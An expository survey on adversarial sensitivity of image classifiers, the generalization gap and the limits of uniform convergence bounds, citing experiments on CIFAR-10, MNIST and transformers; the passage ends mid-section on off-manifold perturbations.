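# Adversarial sensitivity, the generalization gap and the limits of uniform convergence

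## Training error, test error, perturbations and uniform bounds

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and trucks, or emails into spam and the rest. A training algorithm builds the classifier from examples that people have already labelled. The classifier is useful only if it also handles inputs that were not among those examples, which learning theorists call generalization. Today's image classifiers are mostly neural networks, functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and they generalize well. Yet many of them change their answer when someone alters an input by an amount too small to see. Whether this fragility is a symptom of poor generalization that the usual tests miss depends on how one measures fragility and generalization, which have quite different definitions.

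### Errors and the generalization gap

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it can be represented as a list of 3,072 numbers, or as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

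The *training error* of a classifier is the fraction of training examples it gets wrong. Its *true error* is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong. The theory assumes that training and fresh examples are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Nobody knows that distribution, so researchers can't compute the true error and instead estimate it with the *test error*, the fraction of mistakes on labelled examples that were not used in training.

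The *generalization gap* is the true error minus the training error. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the absolute difference instead. This hardly matters in practice, because training lowers the training error and the gap is nearly always positive. A classifier can have a small gap and still be bad. For example, one that labels every CIFAR-10 photograph "frog" is wrong on about 90% of both training and new images, so its gap is close to zero.

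*Overfitting* means a low training error with a large generalization gap. Sutherland (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, illustrates it with curve fitting instead of classification, using polynomials of increasing degree. The data scatter around a cubic curve, so polynomials of higher degree use their extra terms to fit noise. At degree 3 the mean squared error is 0.23 on the training points and 0.34 on the test points. At degree 9 the training error falls to 0.07, but the test error rises to 3.08. At degree 14 the curve passes almost exactly through the training points, and the test error is 778,473.

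### Decision boundaries and perturbations

When an input is only two numbers, one can draw the classifier. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of a shopper at a market in Groningen who predicts from a mango's colour and softness whether it is good. Each mango is a point in a square, and the classifier divides the square into a "good" region and a "bad" one. The line between them is the *decision boundary*. A neural network computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score, so the boundary between two classes lies where their scores are equal.

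The word *margin* has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The *input margin* is the distance from a correctly classified point to the nearest decision boundary. The *output margin* is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. Multiplying every score by ten makes the output margin ten times larger but doesn't move the boundary, so the input margin stays the same.

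A *perturbation* is a change to an input, and two common measures of its size are L2 and L∞ (L-infinity). The L2 size is the straight-line distance between the original input and the changed one, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The L∞ size is the largest change in any single coordinate. Adding 0.007 to all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, is a perturbation of L∞ size 0.007 and L2 size about 0.39. Adding 0.39 to just one of the numbers gives about the same L2 size but an L∞ size about 55 times as large.

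Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest L2 change that would make a network assign a correctly classified image to another class. For every image and network they tried, they found a change that was hard to see, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. An *adversarial example* is an input with a slight change that leaves its true class intact but makes the classifier err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed how the image network GoogLeNet classified a photograph with a perturbation of L∞ size 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

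Such networks do not necessarily react badly to every small disturbance. *Average-case sensitivity* is how much the output changes, on average, under small random changes to the input. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) measured it with the Jacobian norm, the size of the matrix of derivatives of the class probabilities with respect to the input. *Adversarial sensitivity* is how easily the predicted class changes under the worst small change to the input.

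The mango square shows how much average-case and adversarial sensitivity can differ. Suppose a good mango lies at the center of a small circle, and a straight boundary passes at nine tenths of the circle's radius from the mango. A step from the mango to a random point on the circle crosses the boundary about one time in seven, while an adversary who chooses the direction crosses it every time. If the straight boundary is instead far away but has one thin spike that almost touches the mango, random steps rarely land in the spike. The average-case sensitivity therefore stays low, but the adversarial sensitivity is at least as high as before.

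The difference in size between random and worst-case perturbations grows with dimension, even without spikes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that with a flat boundary in d dimensions, random noise must be on the order of √d times as large as the worst-case change to alter the class. The result carries over to boundaries that curve gently enough. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. A classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the case that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed, shows why. An adversary nudges every coordinate by the same tiny amount in whichever direction raises the sum, so the total effect grows in proportion to d, whereas random nudges mostly cancel.

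Szegedy and colleagues had already made a similar measurement on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One of their small networks made no training errors and misclassified 1.64% of the test digits. Adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 led to an error rate of 5%.

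Even untrained networks can be sensitive to adversarial perturbations. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, the classic design for images, with random weights. Under mild assumptions about the architecture, they proved that a perturbation about 1/√d times the length of the input vector is usually enough to flip the output, and that a single step along the gradient finds it. Such a network has not been fitted to any data, so it cannot have overfitted, and its generalization gap is zero apart from chance variation. Adversarial sensitivity therefore does not require overfitting. The two might still occur together in trained networks, but only measurement can settle whether they do.

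### Networks that fit random labels

The size of the gap is itself a puzzle. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so a photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck". They then trained standard networks on this data with the same settings they had used for the original labels. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The researchers had expected training to fail, or at least to slow down substantially.

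| Network | Training accuracy, true / random labels | Test accuracy, true / random labels | Estimated gap, true / random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100% / 100% | 85.75% / 9.78% | 14 / 90 points |
| AlexNet | 100% / 99.82% | 76.07% / 9.86% | 24 / 90 points |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | 100% / 100% | 52.39% / 10.48% | 48 / 90 points |

On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network reproduced 95.2% of about a million random labels. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still matched every training label, including the wrong ones. The test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

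*Interpolation* means fitting every training label exactly, including wrong ones. When labels are noisy, this sets a minimum generalization gap. If the best possible classifier has a true error of 10%, an interpolating classifier has a training error of zero and a true error of at least 10%. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, its gap will therefore be at least ten percentage points, however much data it is trained on.

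The experiment is awkward for theory because so little changed between the two runs. The Inception network had the same 1,649,402 weights, the same training algorithm and the same images each time, yet the gap was 14 points in one case and 90 in the other. Regularization, which covers various techniques that discourage complicated solutions during training, does not account for the better result either. The figures in the table come from training without the two techniques that Zhang and colleagues varied there, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights. Switching both on raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels to 89%, a useful but modest gain.

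Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, remark that decision trees, which classify by a sequence of simple questions, can, like neural networks, memorize random data and still generalize on real data. This is not mysterious for trees, because a tree that memorizes random labels grows larger than one that fits real labels. A neural network has the same number of weights in both cases, so that number can't explain why some of its solutions generalize better than others.

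### Bounds for many classifiers at once

A theory of generalization should deliver an upper limit on the gap, ideally one that people can compute without test data. The easy case is a classifier that someone has settled on before drawing any examples. Each of m independent examples is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "mistake" with a probability equal to the true error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed fraction of mistakes can stray: for any ε, the chance that it differs from the true error by ε or more is at most

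2e^(−2mε²).

With 10,000 test examples this puts the test error within 0.014 of the true error with 95% confidence, however complicated the classifier.

The same reasoning fails for the training error, because the algorithm chose the classifier after looking at the examples. If 1,000 classifiers each assign one of two labels by coin toss, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten examples in a training set right. The chance that at least one does is about 62%. An algorithm that picks the best performer will therefore often return a classifier with a training error of zero and a true error of 50%.

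The standard remedy is to demand a guarantee for every classifier that the algorithm could have picked, all at the same time. It then covers the one that the algorithm did pick. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the textbook derivation for a finite set H of classifiers, which must not depend on the training data. For each single classifier in H, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading training error to 2e^(−2mε²). The union bound, the elementary fact that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances, then gives

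P(some classifier in H has training and true error more than ε apart) ≤ 2|H|e^(−2mε²),

where |H| is the number of classifiers in the set. Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of failure that one is prepared to accept, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training error and the true error of every classifier in H differ by no more than

√( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

With m = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit for a single fixed classifier is 0.014. For one million classifiers, ln|H| is 13.8 and ln(2/δ) is 3.7, so the limit rises only to about 0.03. The increase is small because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of classifiers. Zhao interprets this logarithm as a description length. It takes 20 bits to specify one classifier in a million, which is too few to memorize the labels of 10,000 examples.

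A neural network with one million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million and the limit rises to about 33. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is *vacuous*, meaning true but useless. Getting it below 1 would take about 11 million training examples, and getting it back to 0.03 would take about 12 billion. For the Inception network in the table, which had 50,000 training images, the formula gives about 19, while the estimated gap on true labels was 0.14.

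The finite-class result is the simplest of many uniform convergence bounds. A *uniform convergence bound* for a set H is a number ε such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the training error and the true error differ by at most ε for all classifiers in H at once. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) define it as the smallest such number. This bound is *two-sided* because it limits the difference in both directions. A *one-sided* bound limits only how far the true error exceeds the training error, which is the direction users worry about.

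Useful bounds also exist when H is infinite. The classical method counts the different ways the classifiers in H can label a finite sample, rather than the classifiers. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest sample that they can label in every possible way. These bounds do not help much for large networks. Zhao notes that they become informative only once there are at least about as many examples as weights.

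Counting the classifiers in the same set more cleverly cannot make the bound useful, because a bound that depends only on H, m and δ has to hold for every data distribution, including one with random labels. The gap in the random-label experiment was 0.9, so the bound must be at least about 0.9 for the true labels as well. This does not refute the classical theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a guarantee covering all distributions requires a small set of classifiers, and that a classifier may generalize well on one particular distribution without such a guarantee.

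The natural reply is to shrink H by leaving out networks that training would never produce on realistic data. Nagarajan and Kolter consider the tightest algorithm-dependent bound, which covers only the classifiers that the training algorithm outputs on typical datasets, and argue that even this bound can fail. They suspect the reason is that gradient descent can produce decision boundaries that are simple overall but have "microscopic complexities". An adversary would also look for small irregularities like these close to the data.

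So research on fragile classifiers and research on the generalization gap may concern the same thing. Does sensitivity, average-case or adversarial, rise and fall with the gap? Can any uniform convergence bound explain why a large network's gap is small? And since measuring how a perturbation changes a network's output requires no labels, can sensitivity replace fresh labelled data when none is available?

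## Average sensitivity to noise and the size of the generalization gap

Novak and colleagues trained more than 300,000 fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, to test whether average-case sensitivity correlates with the generalization gap. Among the networks that fitted all their training data, those that reacted less to small random changes had smaller gaps. Later work found a similar pattern in convolutional networks, but its meaning depends on how researchers measure sensitivity and whether they use it to predict errors or something else.

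### The Jacobian norm and linear-region transitions

A network's scores for the classes are also known as *logits*. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Let Jᵢⱼ be the rate at which the probability of class i changes when input coordinate j changes. These rates form the Jacobian matrix J(x), with a row for each class and a column for each coordinate, so a full CIFAR-10 image has a matrix of 10 by 3,072. The *Jacobian norm* is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries:

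‖J(x)‖ = √( Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ² ).

Novak and colleagues average it over the test images, without using their labels.

To see why the norm measures average-case sensitivity, add noise Δx to the image, with independent coordinates of mean zero and variance ε. If the noise is small, the probability of class i changes by about Σⱼ JᵢⱼΔxⱼ. Squaring this sum produces a term for every pair of coordinates. Terms that pair two different coordinates average out to zero, since the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other. The term that pairs coordinate j with itself averages εJᵢⱼ². Adding up what remains over all coordinates and classes gives

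E‖f(x + Δx) − f(x)‖² ≈ ε‖J(x)‖²,

where f(x) is the list of class probabilities. A network with twice the Jacobian norm therefore has four times the expected squared change. The approximation holds only for noise so small that the rates themselves stay nearly constant.

The norm combines all directions in input space into one number, although very few of them matter. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that in a network trained on CIFAR-10, typically only 10 to 15 of the 3,072 independent input directions have a noticeable effect on the last hidden layer. Random noise falls mostly on the other directions, while a worst-case perturbation can concentrate on those 10 to 15.

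Novak and colleagues' second measure is how often the rates change. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. The logits are a linear function of the input as long as no unit switches between these two states. The units thus divide input space into *linear regions*, and the input enters a new region whenever a unit switches. Novak and colleagues count these *transitions* along a closed path through horizontally shifted copies of a test image. The Jacobian norm corresponds roughly to the slope of the function and the transition count to its curvature.

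Both measures depend heavily on the input point at which they are taken. The researchers trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and moved the input along ellipses through three training digits. Sensitivity dropped sharply near each digit but stayed uniform along random ellipses far from the data. Comparisons between networks should therefore use points on or near the *data manifold*, the small part of input space where realistic inputs lie.

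### Sensitivity and the gap in fully connected networks

Novak and colleagues first compared pairs of networks that shared every setting except one. They kept only pairs in which both networks fitted every CIFAR-10 training image, except when testing *data augmentation*, which here means training on randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images. The gap and the Jacobian norm were both smaller with true labels than with random ones, with data augmentation than without it, and with ReLU units than with HardSigmoid units, whose output levels off at 0 and 1. The ReLU result surprised the researchers, since one might expect units with a bounded output to dampen noise.

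In the last comparison, networks trained on small batches of images had smaller gaps and lower norms than networks trained on all 50,000 images at every step. The full-batch networks were also trained with a different optimizer, L-BFGS, so the result can't be attributed to batch size alone. This was the only comparison in which the transition count did not fall along with the gap.

The researchers then varied the networks' width (1 to 65,536 units), depth (2 to 65 layers), activation function (five types), optimizer (five types), learning rate and initial weight scale all at once. On CIFAR-10, 2,160 networks reached 100% training accuracy, and among them the Jacobian norm rose with the generalization gap. The same relationship appeared on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes).

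For networks with no training errors, the generalization gap equals the test error. The comparison only makes sense for these networks, because a low Jacobian norm suggests low test error only in a network that already fits its training data. A classifier that labels every image "frog", for example, has a Jacobian norm of zero but a high test error.

Transition counts did not predict the generalization gap across networks of different sizes. A larger network has more units that can switch, so the count mostly reflected the number of units. This is a serious weakness for a measure of generalization, because large networks often generalized better. The network that generalized best had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the data. Novak and colleagues suspect that large networks have more insensitive solutions available, but they did not test this.

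The researchers also tested whether the norm predicts which individual images a network misclassifies. They plotted it against the loss on 1,000 test images for each dataset, using five networks. Networks misclassified most of the images with the highest norms, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified ones.

The softmax function accounts for this. With only two classes, let p be the probability that the network assigns to the true class and z the difference between the two logits. The chain rule gives

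‖J(x)‖ = √2 · p(1 − p) · ‖∂z/∂x‖.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network is undecided (p = 0.5) and 0.0099 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. If the logits have the same slope in both confident cases, a confident mistake has the same norm as a confident correct answer. Novak and colleagues derive an approximate version of this result for more than two classes, assuming that the slopes of the logits vary little between classes and images. The norm can therefore help identify images the network is unsure about, but not its confident errors.

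### Random noise and test loss in convolutional networks

One way around this problem is to measure sensitivity before the softmax. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input coordinate and recorded the change in each logit. They averaged this change over the K logits and defined sensitivity, S, as the variance of that average over test images and noise draws.

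They trained several types of convolutional networks, including VGG networks and ResNets, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on the full test set. Across these networks, the logarithms of S and the *test loss* had a correlation of 0.97. The test loss is the average of −ln p over the test images, where p is again the probability of the true class. The value of −ln p is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so a few very confident mistakes can raise the loss even as the number of mistakes falls.

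Forouzesh and colleagues derive the relationship in three steps:

1. They suppose that the network gives all the probability that the true class lacks to a single wrong class. The squared error of the probabilities is then 2(1 − p)². When p is close to 1, −ln p is about 1 − p, so the loss is roughly the square root of half the squared error.
2. The squared error has three parts. *Bias* is the error of the average prediction over many training runs, *variance* is the spread of the runs around that average, and the rest comes from noise in the labels. They assume clean labels and take the bias to be about as small as the training loss, which is close to zero. Only the variance remains.
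3. They treat the weights as independent random numbers with mean zero. Around any given input, a ReLU network without constant terms is a weighted sum of the input coordinates. Drawing new weights makes the output vary in proportion to the size of the input, and adding noise makes it vary in proportion to the size of the noise. The variance is therefore about S times the ratio of the two mean squares, σₓ²/σ_ε².

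Passing the result through the softmax adds a factor of (K − 1)/K, which leads to

L ≈ √( (K − 1)/(2K) · S · σₓ²/σ_ε² ).

The test loss L should thus grow with the square root of S, and one can compute the right-hand side without a single label.

Forouzesh and colleagues call the approximation crude, and its assumptions do not fit together well. The first step assumes a very confident network, but the softmax calculation expands around logits of zero, where each of the ten classes has a probability of 10%. Training also makes the weights depend on each other and on the data, so a calculation that treats them as independent leaves out what a network has learned.

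It is a better description of a network that has not been trained. If the weights come from a standard normal distribution, a network with D inputs and M hidden layers of H units has

S = (D/K) · (H/2)^M · σ_ε².

Each layer sums H random contributions, and the ReLU units block half of them on average. So if two networks have the same H^M, the deeper, narrower one has lower S. A network with four layers of 500 units and one with five layers of 165 units have almost the same (H/2)^M, and they also had the same sensitivity and test loss after training.

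Forouzesh and colleagues found that S before training was closely related to the test loss after training, so it could be used to choose an architecture without training each candidate. The result requires standard normal initial weights and no regularization. The usual Xavier and He initializations shrink the weights of wide layers, which makes S the same for every width, so it can't rank the networks.

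The relationship also appeared when the training method changed. Dropout and batch normalization, two common regularization techniques, lowered both S and the test loss. The relationship appeared outside image classification too, in networks that predict Boston house prices from 14 features such as the local crime rate.

### Other explanations for the correlation

Part of the close match between sensitivity and test loss probably comes from the scale of the logits. Multiplying all logits by ten changes no prediction but makes S 100 times as large. The test loss becomes roughly ten times as large, because the network makes each mistake with much more confidence. On a logarithmic plot, differences in scale alone would therefore place networks along a line with a slope of one half, the same slope that the derivation predicts. Some of the networks in the experiment started from standard normal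 weights, which give wide and deep networks very large logits.

This problem also arose in an experiment on MNIST. For a set of four-layer networks, Forouzesh and colleagues report that S had a correlation of 0.96 with the test loss but −0.76 with the error rate, so the more sensitive networks tended to make fewer errors. After they applied temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant so that a network's confidence matches its accuracy, the correlation between S and the error rate was 0.09. In this experiment, sensitivity before the softmax did not reliably predict the generalization gap as measured in errors.

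The two groups also disagree about where to measure. In a comparison of VGG networks and ResNets with test accuracies of up to 87%, Forouzesh and colleagues obtained these correlations with the test loss:

| Measure | Before softmax | After softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Response to random noise (S) | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Novak and colleagues had found the opposite, that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities. Both results may be right, because one group was mainly predicting the test loss and the other the gap in accuracy. The test loss depends on the scale of the logits, as do the measures taken before the softmax, but the gap in accuracy does not. The norm of the Jacobian of the probabilities also contains the factor p(1 − p), which is large when a network is unsure, and networks that are often unsure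 tend to make more mistakes. Some of the correlation that Novak and colleagues found may therefore reflect confidence more than the slope of the function.

In several of the paired comparisons, the sensitivity and the gap also have an obvious common cause. A network that fits random labels has to give different answers for similar images, so its output must change over short distances. Its gap is large however smoothly the output changes. Data augmentation teaches a network to ignore shifts and flips, but it also provides more varied training data, and either effect could reduce the gap. The large sweep does not depend on any one of these choices, but it still shows only a correlation. Showing that low sensitivity reduces the gap would require changing the sensitivity while holding the other causes fixed.

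Whether low sensitivity to noise goes with a small generalization gap also depends on the task. A photograph of a frog still shows a frog after a small change to its pixels, so the correct classifier is itself insensitive to noise. Novak and colleagues restrict their conclusions to image classification and say that the same preference for insensitive functions may not be justified for other tasks, such as weather forecasting. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones, is an extreme case because flipping any bit changes the answer. A classifier that solves it perfectly has a gap of zero and the highest possible sensitivity.

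### Transformers

Much of the work on the sensitivity of transformers, the networks behind today's language models, uses strings of bits, for which sensitivity is easy to define exactly. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit changes the output. Parity has a sensitivity of 1, and a function that depends on only 4 of 40 bits has a sensitivity of at most 0.1.

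In one experiment, transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one element at a time, trained on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with coin-toss labels. Both fitted the training data perfectly, and the transformers ended up much less sensitive. Their lower sensitivity did not reduce the generalization gap, which was 50 percentage points for both, because no classifier can predict coin tosses. When the labels instead came from functions that depend on only a few bits, with 10% of the training labels wrong, transformers generalized almost perfectly while LSTMs overfitted badly. A bias toward insensitive functions helped in this case because the correct function was also insensitive.

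In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to images and text. They added noise to one patch of an image, or to the numerical representation of one piece of a word, and recorded how often the predicted class changed. They used different noise levels for different datasets, so the numbers below are comparable only within a row.

| Data | Transformers | Other networks |
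|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-simple 0.0014, ViT-small 0.0050 | ResNet-18 0.083, DenseNet-121 0.367 |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/16 0.019 | ConvNeXt 0.034 |
| MRPC (sentence pairs) | RoBERTa 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
| QQP (question pairs) | RoBERTa 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

Transformers were less sensitive in every case, but their generalization gaps were not smaller. The CIFAR-10 networks had similar training and test accuracies, although the most sensitive was about 260 times as sensitive as the least. Both ImageNet networks had a training and validation accuracy of 85%. So the relationship that Novak and colleagues found among fully connected networks does not hold between transformers and other designs.

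The size of the difference also depends on the kind of noise. ResNet-18 was about 17 times as sensitive as ViT-small to noise on one patch at a time, but only about twice as sensitive to weaker noise spread over the whole image.

Lower sensitivity was associated with robustness to corrupted images. The transformers were more accurate than the convolutional networks on nearly all the corruptions that Vasudeva and colleagues tried, including blur and fog. Adding a penalty on sensitivity during training improved robustness further. The correlational studies lack this kind of intervention, but Vasudeva and colleagues measured its effect on altered images, whereas the generalization gap concerns new images from the same distribution as the training images.

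Vasudeva and colleagues have only indirect evidence about the generalization gap. The penalty also led to a flatter minimum, where perturbing the weights changes the outputs less. One measure of this change fell from 39.2 to 9.0. Flat minima often generalize better, though Vasudeva and colleagues acknowledge exceptions.

A single transformer followed over the course of training shows a more direct link between sensitivity and the generalization gap. It was trained to add two numbers modulo 113, a task known for *grokking*, in which test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training data. Training accuracy reached its ceiling by epoch 500, but test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 9,800. Sensitivity fell steadily from epoch 3,000, long before test accuracy visibly improved. It rose again for a while after the jump, so even in this one network it did not simply follow the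 gap.

Theory supports the idea that transformers favour insensitive functions. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that for long inputs a transformer can fit a sensitive function only at a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights spoil the fit. Hahn and Rofin caution that favouring insensitive functions may not help on real-world tasks. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related preference for transformers with random weights and reports that it persists after training. Yet transformers did learn one function that the theory predicts to be effectively unlearnable, at least for inputs of practical length.

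The preference can also lead a transformer to the wrong function. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings with some bits flipped at random, then tested them on clean strings. The transformers did well on parities and some majority votes over a few bits. They typically failed on randomly chosen functions of a few bits, even when their accuracy on fresh noisy strings was close to the best possible, so more tests on noisy strings would not have revealed the failure. The best predictor of labels from noisy strings is usually less sensitive than the function that produced the labels, and the transformers learned something simpler than the true function.

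## Adversarial sensitivity and the generalization gap

Average-case sensitivity rose with the generalization gap among fully connected networks that fitted their training data, but adversarial sensitivity follows the gap much less closely. Wrong training labels can sharply raise adversarial sensitivity while the test error hardly changes, and training methods that lower adversarial sensitivity often make a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

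Most of the evidence concerns *robust error*, the fraction of inputs for which some perturbation up to a set size makes the classifier err. Researchers estimate it by attacking the classifier, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). This method changes the input in repeated small steps that raise the loss, and moves it back within the size limit whenever a step exceeds it. An attack can miss a perturbation that would have worked, so the true robust error may be higher than measured. *Clean error* is the error on unaltered inputs.

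*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet networks and finds that the more accurate ones are easier to fool. On one of its fitted curves, the L∞ perturbation needed to fool a network shrinks by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But the networks also differ in architecture and training, as Stutz, Hein and Schiele point out in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018). When they kept the network fixed and varied only the number of training images, test error changed but adversarial sensitivity barely did.

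### Mislabelled training examples

If a training photograph of a cat is mislabeled "dog", an interpolating network classifies that photograph as "dog". It also classifies a small region around the photograph as "dog", because its scores change continuously. Fresh images rarely fall in this region, so the test error barely rises. But many cat photographs may lie only a short distance from it, and each of them then has an adversarial example.

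Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this idea into a theorem. In a simplified version, the data lie in N balls of radius ρ. Each ball holds an equal share of the probability and only one of two classes, and noise flips each training label with probability η. The proof has three steps:

1. A training example lands in a given ball with a wrong label with probability η/N. The chance that none of m examples does so is (1 − η/N)^m, which is at most e^(−ηm/N).
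2. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the N balls contains no mislabelled example is at most N·e^(−ηm/N). This is no more than δ once m ≥ (N/η)·ln(N/δ).
3. Every input then shares a ball with a mislabelled training example, which is at most 2ρ away. A classifier that fits all the training labels errs at that example, so a perturbation of size 2ρ is enough to fool it on any input.

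With 100 balls, 1% label noise and δ = 0.05, about 76,000 examples are enough. The theorem covers every interpolating classifier, including one that is wrong only at the mislabelled points. That classifier has a clean error of zero and a robust error of 100%. If the test labels are as noisy as the training labels, its generalization gap is one percentage point.

To test the idea, Sanyal and colleagues took two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1, and made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to copies of them. They flipped some labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers. When the added noise was weak, the copies were too similar for the network to memorize the wrong labels, and both clean and robust error stayed low. With a noise variance of 1, the network fitted every label. Over a range of label-noise rates, its clean test error stayed close to zero while its robust error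 rose sharply. Robust error also grew much faster than clean error on the full MNIST dataset as the share of random labels increased.

The network fitted the correct labels first. At iteration 20, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the attack found far fewer adversarial examples than at iteration 160, after it had fitted them. In the network's internal representation, altered zeros lay close to the zeros mislabeled "1". These results support the proposed mechanism and suggest why stopping training early can make a network more robust.

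Sanyal and colleagues also found mislabelled images in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, but acknowledge that real classifiers are far more vulnerable than memorized noise alone would make them. The theorem also implies little about small perturbations if covering the data requires large balls. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger version but reports that natural label errors harm robustness less than uniformly random ones. This may be because natural errors cluster on ambiguous images and leave other parts of the data untouched.

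Benign overfitting occurs when a classifier fits noisy labels and still generalizes well. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that fitting noise can make adversarial risk very large even when the true function is robust. But *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have nearly optimal clean and robust risk, provided the perturbations are moderate. The results are compatible because a memorized error affects robustness only for inputs that a perturbation can move close enough to it. In high dimensions, with few training examples, most inputs may have no mislabelled example nearby.

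### Fragile networks trained on clean labels

A network can also become fragile without any wrong labels. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied data that form k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and all examples in a cluster share one of two labels. The classifier is a two-layer ReLU network of any width, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

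Many settings of the weights fit such data, and gradient flow favours some of them over others, a tendency known as its *implicit bias*. Once the training loss is small enough, the network moves towards a solution that meets the first-order conditions for minimizing the size of the weights while giving every training example an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Frei and colleagues proved that, given at least k·ln²d training examples, every such solution classifies nearly all fresh examples correctly, so the generalization gap is close to zero. But if both classes have a substantial share of the clusters, a perturbation on the order of √(d/k) flips the network's answer on nearly every input. For the same data, there is a network that withstands perturbations of size √d/8.

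We can see where the difference comes from in an idealized case with 100 exactly perpendicular clusters in 10,000 dimensions, where the input x is at the centre of one cluster.

- **A robust network** has one ReLU unit per cluster. The unit for the centre μ computes 4(μ·x)/d − 2, which is 2 at its own centre and negative at all the others. Only one unit is active near the input, so the output changes by at most 4/√d = 0.04 per unit of distance. Bringing it to zero takes a perturbation of size 50.
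- **A linear classifier** can add up all the centres, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, and divide by d. Its output at each centre is +1 or −1, as it should be. But a perturbation can push along all 100 centres at once, which changes the output by √(k/d) = 0.1 per unit of distance, so a size of 10 is enough.

The trained ReLU network is not linear, but Frei and colleagues proved that it is also sensitive to all the cluster directions at once. The same perturbation, up to sign, works for nearly all inputs and for every network that training could converge to. This fits the common observation that adversarial perturbations made for one network often work on others.

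The network stays fragile even if it is made wider or, up to a very large limit, trained on more data. According to the law of robustness, a network may need many weights to fit its data smoothly, but in this setting many weights are not enough. The proof covers only two-layer networks on well-separated clusters, so it can't establish how much of the fragility of image classifiers has the same cause.

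One experiment by Sanyal and colleagues is at least consistent with a similar effect. They trained one ResNet-50 on the broad classes of CIFAR-100 and another on the narrow classes within them, then combined the narrow-class scores into broad-class scores. The network trained on narrow classes had lower robust error at every perturbation size they tried.

### Perturbations on and off the data manifold

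Test error depends only on inputs that the data distribution can produce, but an adversary can choose inputs it never produces. In MNIST-like images, for example, some background pixels are always black. A perturbation that lightens them creates an image that never occurs in a test set, so a network can misclassify it without affecting its test error.

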